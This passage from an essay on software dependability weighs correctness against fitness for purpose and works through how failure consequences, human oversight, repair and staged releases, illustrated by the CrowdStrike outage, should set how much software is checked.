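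De Millo and his co-authors didn't claim that this process is quick or infallible. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, American and Japanese mathematicians reached contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group reached it by another method.

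The paper argued that program verifications get no such scrutiny. They are long, tedious and specific to one program, so nobody explains them to a colleague in the corridor or adapts them to a new problem. People can only take them on faith or reject them.

Proof assistants have since resolved much of this objection. Nobody has to read every step of the seL4 proof, because a program checks them all. But people have to read the specification and the assumptions, and the 1979 argument still applies to those. Pike found contradictory assumptions in a verified theory, which is the kind of correction De Millo and his co-authors had in mind.

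The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered them in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. He has since said that the paper made excellent observations, but he thinks it framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he concedes there were quite a few of them. Shaw avoids this false choice by keeping proof among the engineer's methods. She also shares the paper's complaints that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are complex.

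In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that verification could never be a general and completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform. He reasoned that people can deduce facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of that structure, which makes a physical machine do something, and deduction can't guarantee what a physical machine will do.

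The article caused an uproar. One letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, protested that verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. Decades later, Ladkin (2019) offered a refutation a few lines long in *Fetzer*: verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and any program provably meets a specification that is always true, so verification is possible.

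Ladkin refutes the literal claim, but only by using a specification that requires nothing. For any useful specification, a proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware, as Hoare and the seL4 team acknowledged. Fetzer's argument is a good reason to avoid the word "guarantee", but it does little to help engineers decide whether a particular proof is worth having. Shaw's case doesn't depend on Fetzer's argument, since her premises would hold even if computers never broke down.

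### What a credential records

If complete specifications are rare, developers need another way to record what they know about software. Shaw proposed the credential, an open-ended set of entries that people add to and revise as they learn more. In her 1996 version, each entry recorded an attribute, its value, and how credible the value is. In 2007 she and Christopher Scaffidi added provenance, which records where the value came from. When another component changes, developers can use provenance to find the entries whose values came from it and need updating.

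Shaw gives an example for latency, the delay before a system responds:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| latency | at most 10 ms | 90% of the time | requirement |
| latency | a probability distribution | high | model prediction |
| latency | 8 ± 2 ms | high | benchmark |
| latency | 9 ± 5 ms | low | observed |
| latency | risky interactions | medium | human judgment |

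A conventional specification would contain only the first row. The other rows hold evidence about whether the system meets that specification. The benchmark, a standard test under controlled conditions, gave a faster and steadier result than observation did. The last row records someone's judgment, rather than a number, that certain interactions could cause trouble.

It is hard to say whether this system is good enough. Suppose delays follow a bell curve. If "±" means one standard deviation, about 84% of responses would arrive within 10 milliseconds on the benchmark figures and about 58% on the observed figures, so the system fails on both. If "±" means two standard deviations, the shares are about 98% and 66%, so the system passes on the benchmark figures but fails on the observed ones. A developer would then have to choose between a credible measurement taken under artificial conditions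 and a doubtful one that may be closer to real use.

In the first row of Shaw's notation, "90% of the time" is part of the requirement, though it sits in the column for credibility. Shaw also leaves open how developers should weigh conflicting entries, suggesting only that they borrow techniques from systematic reviews, which researchers use to combine studies of varying quality. A credential therefore records what people know about the software better than a specification does, but it doesn't determine whether they should release it.

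### Whether fitness replaces correctness or absorbs it

Kang and Shaw present fitness as a better goal than correctness, but they write that for critical systems fitness can still mean traditional correctness, wherever a formal proof is the best way to establish it. Correctness then becomes a special case of fitness, and a proof is one of several possible provenances in a credential. A fully verified program would have an entry that gives its behaviour as the value, very high credibility, and "proven" as the provenance.

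A defender of correctness could similarly argue that fitness belongs in the specification. "At most 10 milliseconds, 90% of the time" is already precise, so developers could specify it and verify the system against it. A broad enough specification can include any definition of "good enough" that people can state exactly. This argument fails only for needs that nobody has managed to state, such as those of Brooks's client.

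The two camps are therefore closer in theory than their slogans suggest. Berry already asked for proof only where a product's purpose requires it, and Hoare accepted that testing is sometimes adequate. They still disagree about who has to justify what. A team that skips a proof has fallen short if the standard is correctness, and must explain why. If the standard is fitness, the team must explain why its checks are enough for this use, and a team that wants to spend years on a proof must explain that too. The two standards should lead to much the same work for a flight control system. They differ most for software like Seemann's management reports, which few people would call critical but where mistakes still matter.

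### The charge that fitness excuses carelessness

Since fitness has no fixed threshold, a lazy team could call whatever it has built "good enough". Shaw anticipates this objection. She argues that developers who give up on full correctness take on a new obligation to decide how much confidence each important property needs and then to reach that level. In her view, current practice is careless because developers profess an ideal of correctness while ignoring that they can't meet it.

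Once developers have set these levels, they pick the cheapest combination of techniques that will reach them. They put the levels and techniques into an assurance plan with its own budget, so that some checking happens during design, before there is code to test.

Seemann's reporting team planned to fix bugs after release. Shaw allows for this, since her options include releasing software and relying on user feedback. But her rule would have required the team to ask first what the organisation did with its figures and whether anyone would notice a wrong one. The answers would have made waiting for complaints hard to defend.

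The weak point is that Shaw gives developers the duty but names nobody to check that they have carried it out. In 2021 Shaw remarked that with mass-market and cloud software, users are "pretty much on your own" in working out whether it is good enough for them. Most users have no way to do this. The National Research Council also lets developers and buyers choose the level of dependability, but it wants developers to state their claims for their software explicitly and to produce evidence that an expert could examine. Credentials could serve the same purpose if developers showed them to their customers.

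### Software that is fit for a bad purpose

Kang and Shaw raise another objection to their own view. Fitness measures software against its intended use, and the intention may be wrong. Suppose an organisation trains an AI system on its past decisions to decide new cases the same way. If the past decisions were discriminatory, a system that reproduces them faithfully will discriminate too, even though it is arguably correct and is fit for the purpose its developers intended.

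A formal proof would not protect against this, because it would show only that the program meets a specification written with the same intention. The objection therefore does not favor correctness, since it applies to any standard that takes the purpose as given.

Smith had asked whose purpose counts. In his example the people want peace, and the president takes this to mean a strong defence. The defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who writes a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without contributing to peace.

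As a remedy, Kang and Shaw ask for trustworthiness as well as fitness. Their list of its elements, which includes safety, privacy, accountability and fairness, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They add that trustworthiness depends on how users perceive a system as well as on what its developers intended, so a system might be trustworthy in one setting but not another.

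The list includes considerations that a narrow reading of "intended use" would omit, and developers could enter many of them in a credential as further properties. But it gives no way to resolve conflicts between them, or disagreements among the people affected about what is fair. Perception is also an unreliable guide, since applicants may trust a system that discriminates against them. Kang and Shaw accept that the criteria for success are hard to define for such problems and may be partly ethical and political. Developers can measure how well a system serves a purpose, but they have no special authority to decide whether the purpose is good.

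## How consequence and human oversight set the amount of checking

Once people have agreed on what a system is for, developers still have to decide how thoroughly to check it. Shaw bases this decision on the consequences of a failure and the likelihood that a person will catch it in time, and she plots familiar applications against the two. When a process is fully automated and its failure would be catastrophic, developers should assure its correctness. Other software only has to be good enough. She thinks the vast majority of applications are in this second group, because their failures have fairly minor consequences and people are watching.

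Shaw places the pacemaker and the automatic shutdown of a nuclear power plant at the critical extreme, far from the cinema app. A filmgoer given the wrong time loses an evening at worst, and can check with the cinema before setting out. A patient can't inspect each pulse from a pacemaker and correct the bad ones. Shaw worries most about self-driving vehicles, because companies are in a hurry to release autonomous software among the public.

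She also describes an office worker, Frieda, who adapts her company's budget spreadsheet to her own department every year. Frieda changes a little at a time and tries some current numbers at each step to see whether the results seem right. She has no specification, but a spreadsheet like hers can be good enough without proof because she watches it closely and most mistakes would require only some rework.

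Companies assigned severity levels to their bugs without regard to context. Shaw's figure instead classifies uses of software, so the same bug can be harmless in one application and intolerable in another.

### The figure since 2000

The original figure appeared in 2000, in a paper about systems assembled from parts that different organisations control. In a companion paper, Raz and Shaw (2000) complained that researchers had studied high-assurance software extensively but paid little attention to how good everyday software must be. Shaw reused the figure in her lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, under the heading "Scaling cost to consequence". She redrew it in 2021 and used that version in both of her 2024 essays.

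The two 2024 captions differ slightly. Shaw describes the figure as showing how dependable software must be, while Kang and Shaw describe it as showing how much validation software needs. A ten-line program and a million-line program at the same point on the figure must be equally dependable, but developers will have to check the longer one far more to reach that level.

In 2026 Shaw called the second axis the degree of automation. She explained it as the diminishing likelihood that a human observer will notice a budding problem and intervene, so it is the old axis reversed. The amount of checking should depend on whether someone would stop a failure. The degree of automation is easy to see, but it is only a rough guide to that. An airliner's autopilot is highly automated, yet two pilots monitor it. Seemann's management reports went to people who read them, and a double-counted figure still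 went uncorrected for months.

### Putting numbers on the axes

Shaw's axes have no units, but simple arithmetic can show how they work together. The formula below is an illustration and doesn't come from her papers. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the software fails on a single use.
- d is the chance that a person stops a failure before it does harm.
- C is the loss if nobody stops it.
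- H is the average loss per use that people are willing to tolerate.

Failures get past the overseer with probability p × (1 − d), and each costs C. The average loss per use is therefore p(1 − d)C. Keeping this at or below H requires

p ≤ H / ((1 − d)C)

Suppose H is one cent. The table gives the highest failure rate that the formula allows.

| Loss if nobody stops the failure | Chance that someone stops it | Highest tolerable failure rate |
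|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| $10 | 0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 million | 99% | 1 in 1 million |
| $1 million | 90% | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 million | 0% | 1 in 100 million |

The limits in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a million. To support the top row's limit with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 uses without a failure, which would take five minutes at one test a second. The bottom row's limit would need about 300 million such tests, which would take nine and a half years. One way to understand the border between Shaw's two regions is that ordinary testing is enough in the top row, but in the bottom row developers need either an enormous amount of testing or a different kind of evidence, such as proof.

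Littlewood and Strigini (2000) support the principle behind C. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, they argue that the consequences of failure should rationally determine how reliable a system must be. But their figures also show that the unit of use matters. Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, while some nuclear protection systems may fail once in 10,000 demands. A nuclear accident could be at least as bad as a plane crash, so the nuclear target looks far too lax if the units are ignored.

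The aviation and reactor targets look much further apart than they are because flight control works continuously, while a protection system acts only when the reactor is already approaching danger. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands would mean one unprotected emergency in about 88 million hours. That is still more frequent than the aviation target allows.

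### Grave consequences with close oversight

Kang and Shaw discuss only two corners of the figure. They think formal specification and proof are justified where consequences are high and oversight is low, and that people can tolerate the error rates of generative AI where consequences are low and oversight is high. They say little about software that could do great harm but has someone watching it closely, such as a system that recommends drug doses for a doctor to approve.

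By the formula, good oversight can make up for any consequence. If overseers stop 99.999% of failures that would each cost $1 million, the software may fail once in 1,000 uses. Software whose failures cost $10 each may fail just as often with no oversight. But the first system is safe only if the estimate of d is right. If overseers actually stop 99% of failures, a difference of about one percentage point, the average loss is a thousand times the agreed limit.

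Someone therefore has to find out how good the oversight is, which can be as hard as measuring the software. To show with 95% confidence that overseers miss fewer than 1 failure in 100,000, an organisation would have to stage about 300,000 failures, and the overseers would have to catch every one. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct evaluation, for reasons that include heavy workloads, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps. Approval records can't replace this evaluation, because a record that a person accepted a piece of work doesn't establish that the work is correct (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026).

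Overseers also need more than attention. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, concluded that effective oversight requires knowledge of what a system can and can't do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, real control over it, and timely intervention. If any one of these is missing, the overseer may be unable to stop a failure. The pilots who landed at Warsaw in 1993 almost certainly noticed that their aircraft wasn't slowing down, but the software kept them from doing anything about it. If each of the four requirements were met 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 81% of the time.

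Oversight is easier to trust when people have something independent to compare the software with. Verified Voting's *Software in dangerous places* objects to relying on the operators of medical devices to do the right thing while the software is crashing. In elections, by contrast, officials can audit paper ballots to detect and correct errors in the software, although getting them to adopt such audits is hard. With an audit, nobody has to spot something odd as it happens. The people who doubted the false missile warning from Thule had an independent check only because Khrushchev happened to be visiting New York.

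When the consequences of failure are high and people oversee the software, a developer can reasonably require less of the software than if nobody were watching, but only to the extent that tests of the oversight justify it. Kang and Shaw's more cautious rule of thumb is to prevent failures whenever the consequences are high, even if someone is watching. Their rule is safer until someone has measured how well the oversight works.

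### Trivial consequences with no oversight

Kang and Shaw also leave out programs that nobody watches and whose failures hardly matter, such as one that chooses a computer's background picture. If a bad choice causes ten cents' worth of annoyance, a tolerance of one cent per use allows the program to fail one time in ten. If the annoyance is worth only one cent, the formula allows the program to fail every time.

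That is harmless for background pictures, but it could be expensive for a billing program. Suppose a phone company handles a billion calls a year and overcharges by one cent on each. No customer is likely to notice, but together they lose $10 million a year. The company therefore needs to consider how often people will use the program when it chooses H. If the total loss must stay below $10,000 a year, H is a thousandth of a cent per call, and the program may overcharge by a cent on only 1 call in 1,000.

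A lack of oversight also means nobody learns whether the estimate of p was right. Frieda would see within minutes that her spreadsheet was adding up the wrong column, but the billing program could go wrong after an update and stay wrong for years. Checking an occasional sample is an easy remedy. If the program is overcharging on 1 call in 100, someone who checks 300 random calls has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Even that isn't worth doing for truly trivial software, but developers should work out the total loss before they decide that a small loss is trivial.

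### Creeping automation

Software rarely stays at one point on the figure. Shaw calls it "creeping automation" when people start by using a program manually, then give it new functions and more autonomy until it approaches the critical region, without anyone reviewing it or requiring better validation. Arrows on the figure show this movement. In 2026 Shaw describes it as a form of mission creep, since successful products tend to accumulate responsibilities, and argues that the required level of confidence should rise with those responsibilities.

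Suppose a company has a program that drafts replies to customers. At first a clerk reads every draft and catches 90% of the bad ones, each of which would cost the company $10 if sent. If the company tolerates an average loss of one cent per reply, the program may fail once in 100 replies. The clerk is busy and the drafts are usually fine, so the company lets the program send them unread, and the limit becomes 1 in 1,000. Later it lets the program issue refunds, so that a mistake can cost $1,000, and the limit becomes 1 in 100,000. Neither change looks dramatic, but if the program still fails once in 100 replies, the average loss is now $10 per reply, 1,000 times the company's tolerance.

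A good track record can hide how much a program depends on the person checking it. If a program fails once in 100 replies and the clerk who checks them catches nine failures out of ten, customers receive only one bad reply in 1,000. A manager who counts complaints will think the program is ten times as reliable as it is, and may therefore remove the clerk. To judge whether the program can work alone, the company needs a record of the errors the clerk corrected.

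The danger can grow even when the software's job stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini describe how people traditionally regarded air traffic control software as not critical to safety, because controllers could take over by manual methods if it failed. As traffic grew, that fallback became less adequate. The same number of controllers may notice a failure just as quickly, but they have more aircraft to keep apart by hand. In the formula, d falls while p stays the same. If controllers could once prevent harm in 99% of failures and can now do so in only 90%, the software must fail a tenth as often to keep the danger the same.

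Littlewood and Strigini note that hospitals, supermarkets and pension offices had come to depend on software for everyday business, often with no other way to do the work. A pension office that replaced its paper files could at first ask experienced clerks to calculate payments by hand. After those clerks retire, a software failure that would earlier have delayed payments may leave pensioners without money.

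Better equipment can also weaken oversight. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room, where operators could monitor data from the whole site. The company gained less control than it had expected. Experienced operators had been able to anticipate trouble by noticing a new smell, a change in sound or a whiff of oil as they walked through the plant. They could not do this from the control room.

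These cases suggest that reviewing software only when its code changes isn't enough. In Jackson's terms, the quality of oversight belongs to E, the facts about the world that a specification relies on. Kang and Shaw treat it this way in their example of a self-driving car, where one assumption is that an attentive driver is ready to take over if a sensor fails. Developers could record such assumptions in a credential, along with a condition for revisiting them, such as a given rise in traffic. Shaw asks for an explicit review but doesn't say what should trigger it or who should do it.

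### The same program in different settings

Shaw calls a model based on consequences and oversight "not totally satisfying", though she doesn't elaborate. One difficulty is that consequences depend on what people do with the software. Shaw allows for this by placing applications on the figure "as used in their customary contexts", but many programs have no single customary context. People use the same spreadsheet program to add up the cost of a party and to decide whether to close a factory. Littlewood and Strigini observed that people widely used spreadsheets to make decisions, with few formal checks, even though researchers had found that errors in them were extremely frequent.

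The company that sells the spreadsheet program can't place it at a single point on the figure, because it doesn't know what each customer stands to lose. The customer knows the stakes but usually doesn't know how often the program fails, and the formula requires both. If the seller published what it knows about failure rates, customers could judge whether the program is reliable enough for their own use. But sellers of office software have had little reason to do this. According to Littlewood and Strigini, office software came with no promise of acceptable reliability.

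### Who bears the loss

The formula treats a loss as the same whoever suffers it, but developers may count only their own. Suppose a failure costs a customer $1 million, nobody is monitoring the software, and the licence limits the seller's liability to a $100 refund. With a tolerance of one cent, the customer needs a failure rate below 1 in 100 million. The seller, counting only refunds, would accept 1 in 10,000, and so could judge the software good enough when the customer would not.

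The customer agreed to the licence, but a pensioner doesn't choose the pension office's database, and a pedestrian doesn't choose the software in a passing car. If the car's maker and owner decide what risk is tolerable, they get the benefits of releasing the software early while other people share the danger. Shaw worries about autonomous vehicles partly because they lack oversight. The lack of consent makes the case worse, and neither axis represents it.

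Averages also hide unfairness. The formula gives the same result for a loss of one cent to each of 100 million people as for a loss of $1 million to one person. Most people would think the second much worse, especially if the loss is an injury that money can't repair. One solution is to add a separate limit on the chance of serious harm, which applies however large the average benefit is. Civil aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic flight-control failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the entire working life of all aircraft of a type. Regulators can impose this limit on behalf of passengers, who have no practical way to negotiate it with the manufacturer.

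Consequence and oversight are still worth considering, but the objection means that the people who choose C and H need to count everyone's losses, and that the developer often has an interest in leaving some out.

### Many failures with one cause

Software also differs from most products in how many copies can fail at once. CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled 8.5 million computers. Shaw cites an estimate of more than $5 billion in damage, or roughly $600 per computer. Someone considering a single office computer might reasonably have placed it well inside the good-enough region, because a $600 loss is unpleasant but not catastrophic.

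The formula does not account for the risk of all the computers failing at once, because it uses only the average loss, which is the same whether they fail a few each day or all on one day. For one computer, with a tolerance of one cent and no oversight, it allows a failure rate of about 1 in 60,000. For the whole release, with $5 billion at stake, it allows almost the same rate, because the potential loss and the tolerated loss are both 8.5 million times as large.

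When failures coincide, each one can do more harm, and people have less chance of containing it. If one hospital's computers fail, other hospitals can take its patients, unless their own computers have failed too. A technician can restart a single crashed office computer within minutes. CrowdStrike found its flaw and distributed a repair within hours, but the disruption lasted for days because people had to restart many of the computers by hand. A developer who estimates C and d from isolated failures will therefore underestimate the danger.

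Connections between systems can have the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2000 that as systems became more closely coupled, failures would spread faster and leave people less room to intervene. Data & Society raises the same concern about AI agents, which work quickly and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can affect much more than the task where it occurred.

This is a strong reason to check shared components more thoroughly than any single use would justify. Shaw names the security of operating systems and other common infrastructure as a particularly important target for verification. This also makes economic sense, because one proof of an operating system can protect everyone who runs it, including people whose own use isn't important enough to justify a proof.

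### One system, many points

A dot on the figure stands for a whole application, but the parts of an application may need very different amounts of checking. In an online shop, customers will soon report a missing photograph, and the loss is small. If the shop leaks their card numbers, the loss may be large, and nobody may notice until thieves use the cards. Placing the whole shop at one point between these two would mean checking the photographs too much and the card numbers too little.

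The National Research Council wanted explicit claims because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Shaw advises proving only the critical *parts* of critical software and setting confidence property by property, which is more detailed than her figure. The shop's developers could therefore apply the figure separately to the photographs, the prices and the card numbers.

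Developers can safely check an unimportant part of a system lightly only if its failure can't spread to an important part. Littlewood and Strigini complained that personal computers often failed to keep applications apart, so that a fault in one could bring down another. If the code that displays a shop's photographs can also read its customers' card numbers, an attacker could use a flaw in that code to steal them, so the code needs as much checking as the payment system. Isolating the code from the rest of the system would allow lighter checking, but the mechanism that isolates it would then be a critical part.

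## When to prevent failures and when to repair them

As a rule of thumb, Kang and Shaw suggest that developers should validate the code and prevent failures when the consequences are high, but may wait to detect a failure and then remediate it when the consequences are low. Remediation can mean repairing the software, undoing the damage or paying for it. For example, an online shop can easily put back a missing photograph after a customer complains, but fixing the code can't make leaked card numbers secret again.

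The main reason for the rule is cost. Shaw argues that near-perfect software is often not worth its cost because handling or even ignoring wrong answers can cost less than preventing them. But the rule covers only the consequences of failure and leaves out the costs of prevention and repair and the chance that a repair comes in time. Any of these can change the decision.

### Where the rule comes from

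Kang and Shaw credit the rule to *Strategies for Achieving Robustness in Coalitions of Systems*, Shaw's 2006 NATO workshop paper. That paper distinguishes preventing problems from reacting to them, but doesn't say the choice should depend on the consequences. Raz and Shaw had made that link in 2000, in *An Approach to Preserving Sufficient Correctness in Open Resource Coalitions*. They wrote that severe consequences justify a large investment in validating some software, whereas people use everyday software in settings where they can tolerate an occasional failure. The 2024 rule combines this observation with the 2006 distinction.

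The coalitions in both titles are temporary combinations of programs, data and services that different organisations control. They are another reason to rely on repair. Shaw explains that the parts may change without notice, so developers have much less assurance about a coalition than about software they control completely. For example, the developers of a travel planner can't prove that an airline's price service will send the same kind of data tomorrow, but they can have the planner reject a fare of zero and try another service.

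Here the choice between prevention and repair depends on what is feasible, however serious the consequences. If a failure of the coalition could kill someone, the rule requires the developers to prevent it, but they may be unable to. They would then have to replace the parts they don't control or restrict what people use the system for.

### Six strategies

The 2006 paper describes three kinds of standard for prevention and three ways of reacting. A program that warns fruit growers about frost can illustrate all six, though the example isn't Shaw's:

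- Global standard: the program must meet the same test for everyone, such as predicting the night's lowest temperature to within two degrees on 95% of nights.
- Relative standard: the program must meet the needs of a particular user. A grower who takes three hours to set up heaters needs an earlier warning than a gardener who only has to bring in a few pots.
- Policy standard: the program must follow rules that an organisation or government has set, such as a growers' cooperative's ban on data from uninspected weather stations.
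- Fault tolerance: the program keeps working when a part fails. It could read three thermometers and use the middle value, so that one broken thermometer does no harm.
- Adaptation: the program changes its behaviour as conditions change, for instance by relying less on a station whose readings have started to drift.
- Economic compensation: an insurer pays the grower for a crop that died because the warning never came.

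A relative standard comes closest to fitness for purpose, since the same program can be good enough for the gardener but not for the grower. Policy can help people who can't judge the software themselves. Kang and Shaw compare such policy to a city's building code, which sets safety rules that ordinary people can follow and reserves some jobs, such as electrical and gas work, for licensed professionals.

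Fault tolerance prevents one failure by reacting to another. When a forecasting program ignores a broken thermometer, it reacts to the thermometer's failure and prevents a false forecast. Developers have to build and check this mechanism before release, so choosing to react doesn't let them postpone all the work.

Shaw includes compensation to show that a remedy need not be technical. Compensation suits losses that money can make up for, such as a ruined crop, better than injuries. It works best when failures are scattered. An insurer can pay one grower in a hundred each year, but may go bankrupt if every grower in the region uses the same program and they all lose their crops on the same night.

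### Gradual failure and self-repair

Raz and Shaw first added a degraded state between working and broken, the two states people often use to describe a system. Their diagram included the chance of moving from each state to another, and recovery was less likely than further decline.

Suppose a working service has a 1% chance of becoming degraded each hour, and a degraded service has a 0.5% chance of recovering. If it never breaks down completely, it will spend two-thirds of its time degraded. If automatic repair raises the hourly chance of recovery to 20%, that share falls to about 5%, even though a working service is still just as likely to degrade.

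Raz and Shaw found even three states too simple, because performance can decline gradually and users differ in how much decline they can tolerate. They pictured performance as an island. The peak is ideal performance, the slopes are degraded service, and anything under water is failure. A slightly blurred video call would be well above the water for two friends, but it might be below the water for a doctor trying to examine a rash.

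Shaw borrowed the idea of homeostasis from biology as a way to keep software near the peak. A body sweats and shivers to hold its temperature steady, without waiting for an emergency. Homeostatic software likewise maintains its normal state, or stays as close to it as possible, as part of its ordinary operation. Shaw's example is background garbage collection, which reclaims memory that a running program no longer uses. Without it, the program might gradually slow down and then crash. Such early repair may keep users from ever experiencing a failure.

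Operators of large online services now use a simple form of self-repair. *Self Healing*, a glossary entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes a control loop that compares the actual state of a system with the state its operators want. If they want ten copies of an application and only eight are running, the loop starts two more.

This loop can correct only the differences it measures. If all ten copies calculate a tax wrongly, the system still matches the operators' description and the loop does nothing. Automatic repair therefore depends on a specification, just as proof does. "Ten copies running" is much easier to specify than the tax code, so this form of repair takes little effort to set up, but the simple specification also limits what it can fix.

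A repair mechanism can also make things worse. Shaw and two colleagues asked designers of adaptive systems to show three things that control engineers routinely establish: that the desired state is achievable, that the corrections move the system towards it, and that this still holds under outside disturbances. For example, a service might start extra copies of itself whenever it responds slowly. If the cause is an overloaded database, each new copy sends the database more requests and slows everything further. The designers would need to find this out before release, by analysis or testing.

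*Self-Healing Systems Will Age* raises a different objection, that living things which heal themselves also grow old and die, and suggests that the two are connected. It contrasts self-healing with established techniques it calls deterministic, such as type checking, testing and formal methods. The comparison with ageing is only an analogy, but software can decline in a similar way. If an operator restarts a program every night because it gradually uses up memory, nobody has to find the cause, and later changes may make the problem worse until the program no longer lasts a day. Developers can guard against this by recording every automatic repair and investigating when repairs become more frequent.

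### What prevention is worth

A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows when prevention is worthwhile. As before, p is the chance of a failure per use, d is the chance that a person stops it in time, and C is the loss if nobody does. The new term, r, is the cost of repairing a failure that someone catches. The formula and its numbers are illustrations and don't come from Shaw's papers.

If the software fails, there is a chance d that someone catches the failure and pays r to repair it. Otherwise the full loss C follows. Preventing the failure completely is therefore worthwhile if its cost per use is below

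p(dr + (1 − d)C)

Suppose the software fails once in 1,000 uses, people catch 95% of failures, a repair costs $20 and an uncaught failure costs $500. The average failure then costs 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $500, or $44, so prevention is worth up to 4.4 cents per use. If an uncaught failure costs $10 million instead, prevention is worth up to about $500 per use. The table compares these figures with the case where nobody catches any failures.

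| Loss from an uncaught failure | Value of prevention per use, nobody catches failures | Value of prevention per use, people catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50 cents | 4.4 cents |
| $10 million | $10,000 | about $500 |

Good repair makes prevention much less valuable in both rows. In the first row, prevention may then be worth less than a proof costs. In the second, it is still worth a great deal, because the 5% of failures that people miss account for almost all the expected loss.

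Developers usually pay for prevention once, then spread the cost over every use. If proving the software free of this failure costs $100,000, the proof pays for itself after about 2.3 million uses with $500 at stake, or after 200 uses with $10 million at stake. Prevention can therefore be worthwhile for a popular program even when each failure costs fairly little, which the rule of thumb leaves out.

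The rule and the formula also lead to different decisions about small failures that are easy to prevent. A tool that spots misspelled variable names may cost far less than a cent per use, so waiting for users to report these mistakes would be wasteful, however minor the consequences.

Even when prevention costs more than the average loss it would avoid, the software may still be unacceptable, because that loss may be more than people will tolerate. In that case they need to improve oversight, limit how they use the software or do without it.

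### When a repair counts as a repair

The calculation uses $20 as the cost of a failure that someone catches. That figure is right only if the repair comes in time to prevent all harm, so someone or something has to detect the failure first. Seemann's double-counted reports went uncorrected for months because nothing drew attention to them.

The damage also has to be reversible. A shop can restore yesterday's prices from a backup and refund the customers it overcharged. A hospital can correct a radiotherapy program in an afternoon but can't undo the radiation patients have already received. Some remedies restore only part of the loss. After a data leak, a bank can replace a stolen card number, but a clinic can't make a medical history private again. Developers should therefore consider how much of the damage they could undo, as well as how quickly they could correct the code.

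Even reversible damage may be hard to repair if it spreads. One wrong address in a customer database takes a minute to correct. But if the database has already sent the address to the billing, delivery and marketing systems, someone has to find and correct every copy, and may miss some because they don't know where they all are.

Finally, people have to repair the damage faster than it spreads. Suppose 100 records are wrong, and automatic copying increases their number by 10% an hour. If staff correct 5% of the wrong records an hour, the number will roughly triple within a day, but if they correct 15% an hour, fewer than 30 will remain.

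Because of these conditions, the severity of a single failure is an unreliable guide to choosing between prevention and repair. One wrong address is trivial, but wrong addresses may be impractical to repair if they spread. A flight simulator crash might cost an airline thousands of dollars in lost training, but staff would notice immediately, restart the simulator and lose nothing else. The rule of thumb works best when developers take into account how well repair would work when they estimate the consequences.

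### Releasing software with a failure allowance

Some organisations plan for repair by setting an error budget, a practice that Google's engineers made widely known. The team sets a target for its service, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is its budget for failure. If the service receives 100 million requests a month, the team may let 100,000 of them fail. A 99.9% target for uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days.

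While the team is within its budget, it can release new features quickly and repair what goes wrong. If it uses up the budget, it stops most releases and works on reliability. The team thus uses the tolerable failure rate to decide what to do next. A team that never uses any of its budget may be too cautious, since it could probably have released improvements sooner.

An error budget includes only the failures that the team measures. A wrong tax calculation that is returned promptly may be recorded as a success. The budget also counts all failures equally unless the team sets separate targets. For an online shop, 100,000 failed payments in one afternoon would then count the same as 100,000 missing thumbnails spread over a month, which customers would hardly notice.

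Staged releases contain failures more directly. A company sends an update to perhaps 1% of its users, watches for trouble, then sends it to 10% and finally to everyone. If the company finds a fault early, most users never receive the faulty update. The first users still bear the risk, so the company should choose volunteers or people who can cope with a failure, and keep a way to restore the old version.

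How much a stage reveals depends on how common the fault is. If an update crashes every computer, testing it on a handful is enough. If it crashes one in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 computers has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and the company would need about 30,000 computers for a 95% chance. Waiting longer helps catch faults that appear only after days of use, but it delays the benefits of the update. For a security update, the delay also leaves the remaining users exposed to attack.

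### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 easily met one of the conditions for repair, because people noticed the failure at once when the faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. Shaw recounts that the company distributed a repair within hours. That was quick by the usual measure of how fast developers fix a bug.

CrowdStrike had corrected the cause centrally, but its customers still had to restart many of the computers by hand, one at a time. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 crashed computers and five technicians, and each restart took 15 minutes. Each technician would need 50 hours, or more than six ordinary working days.

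The failure had also disabled the normal way to repair it. A company that plans to fix its mistakes through updates should ask whether a computer could still receive an update after the company's worst possible mistake. If not, the estimate of r has to include sending a person to the computer.

Restarting the computers didn't reverse all the damage, either, because flights had already been cancelled and patients had already lost appointments. The failure also wasn't contained, since hospitals, banks and airlines all lost computers at the same time. For these reasons, CrowdStrike should have concentrated on prevention, even though a crash on any one office computer would have been a routine repair.

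The rule of thumb gives the same answer, but only if we consider the consequences of the whole release. Suppose one file in 10,000 would cause an outage that costs $5 billion. Preventing such outages would then be worth up to $500,000 for each file the company sends. Loading each file on a few ordinary Windows computers first would cost far less, and very probably would have revealed this flaw without a proof of the entire product.

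Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage even if CrowdStrike had missed the flaw. If the company had stopped after the first 1% of these computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. At roughly $600 each on average, the loss would have been about $50 million instead of $5 billion. CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because these files help its software recognise new kinds of attack, but a delay of even an hour would have been long enough to see computers crashing. In its review of the incident, the company promised to release such files in stages.

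### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

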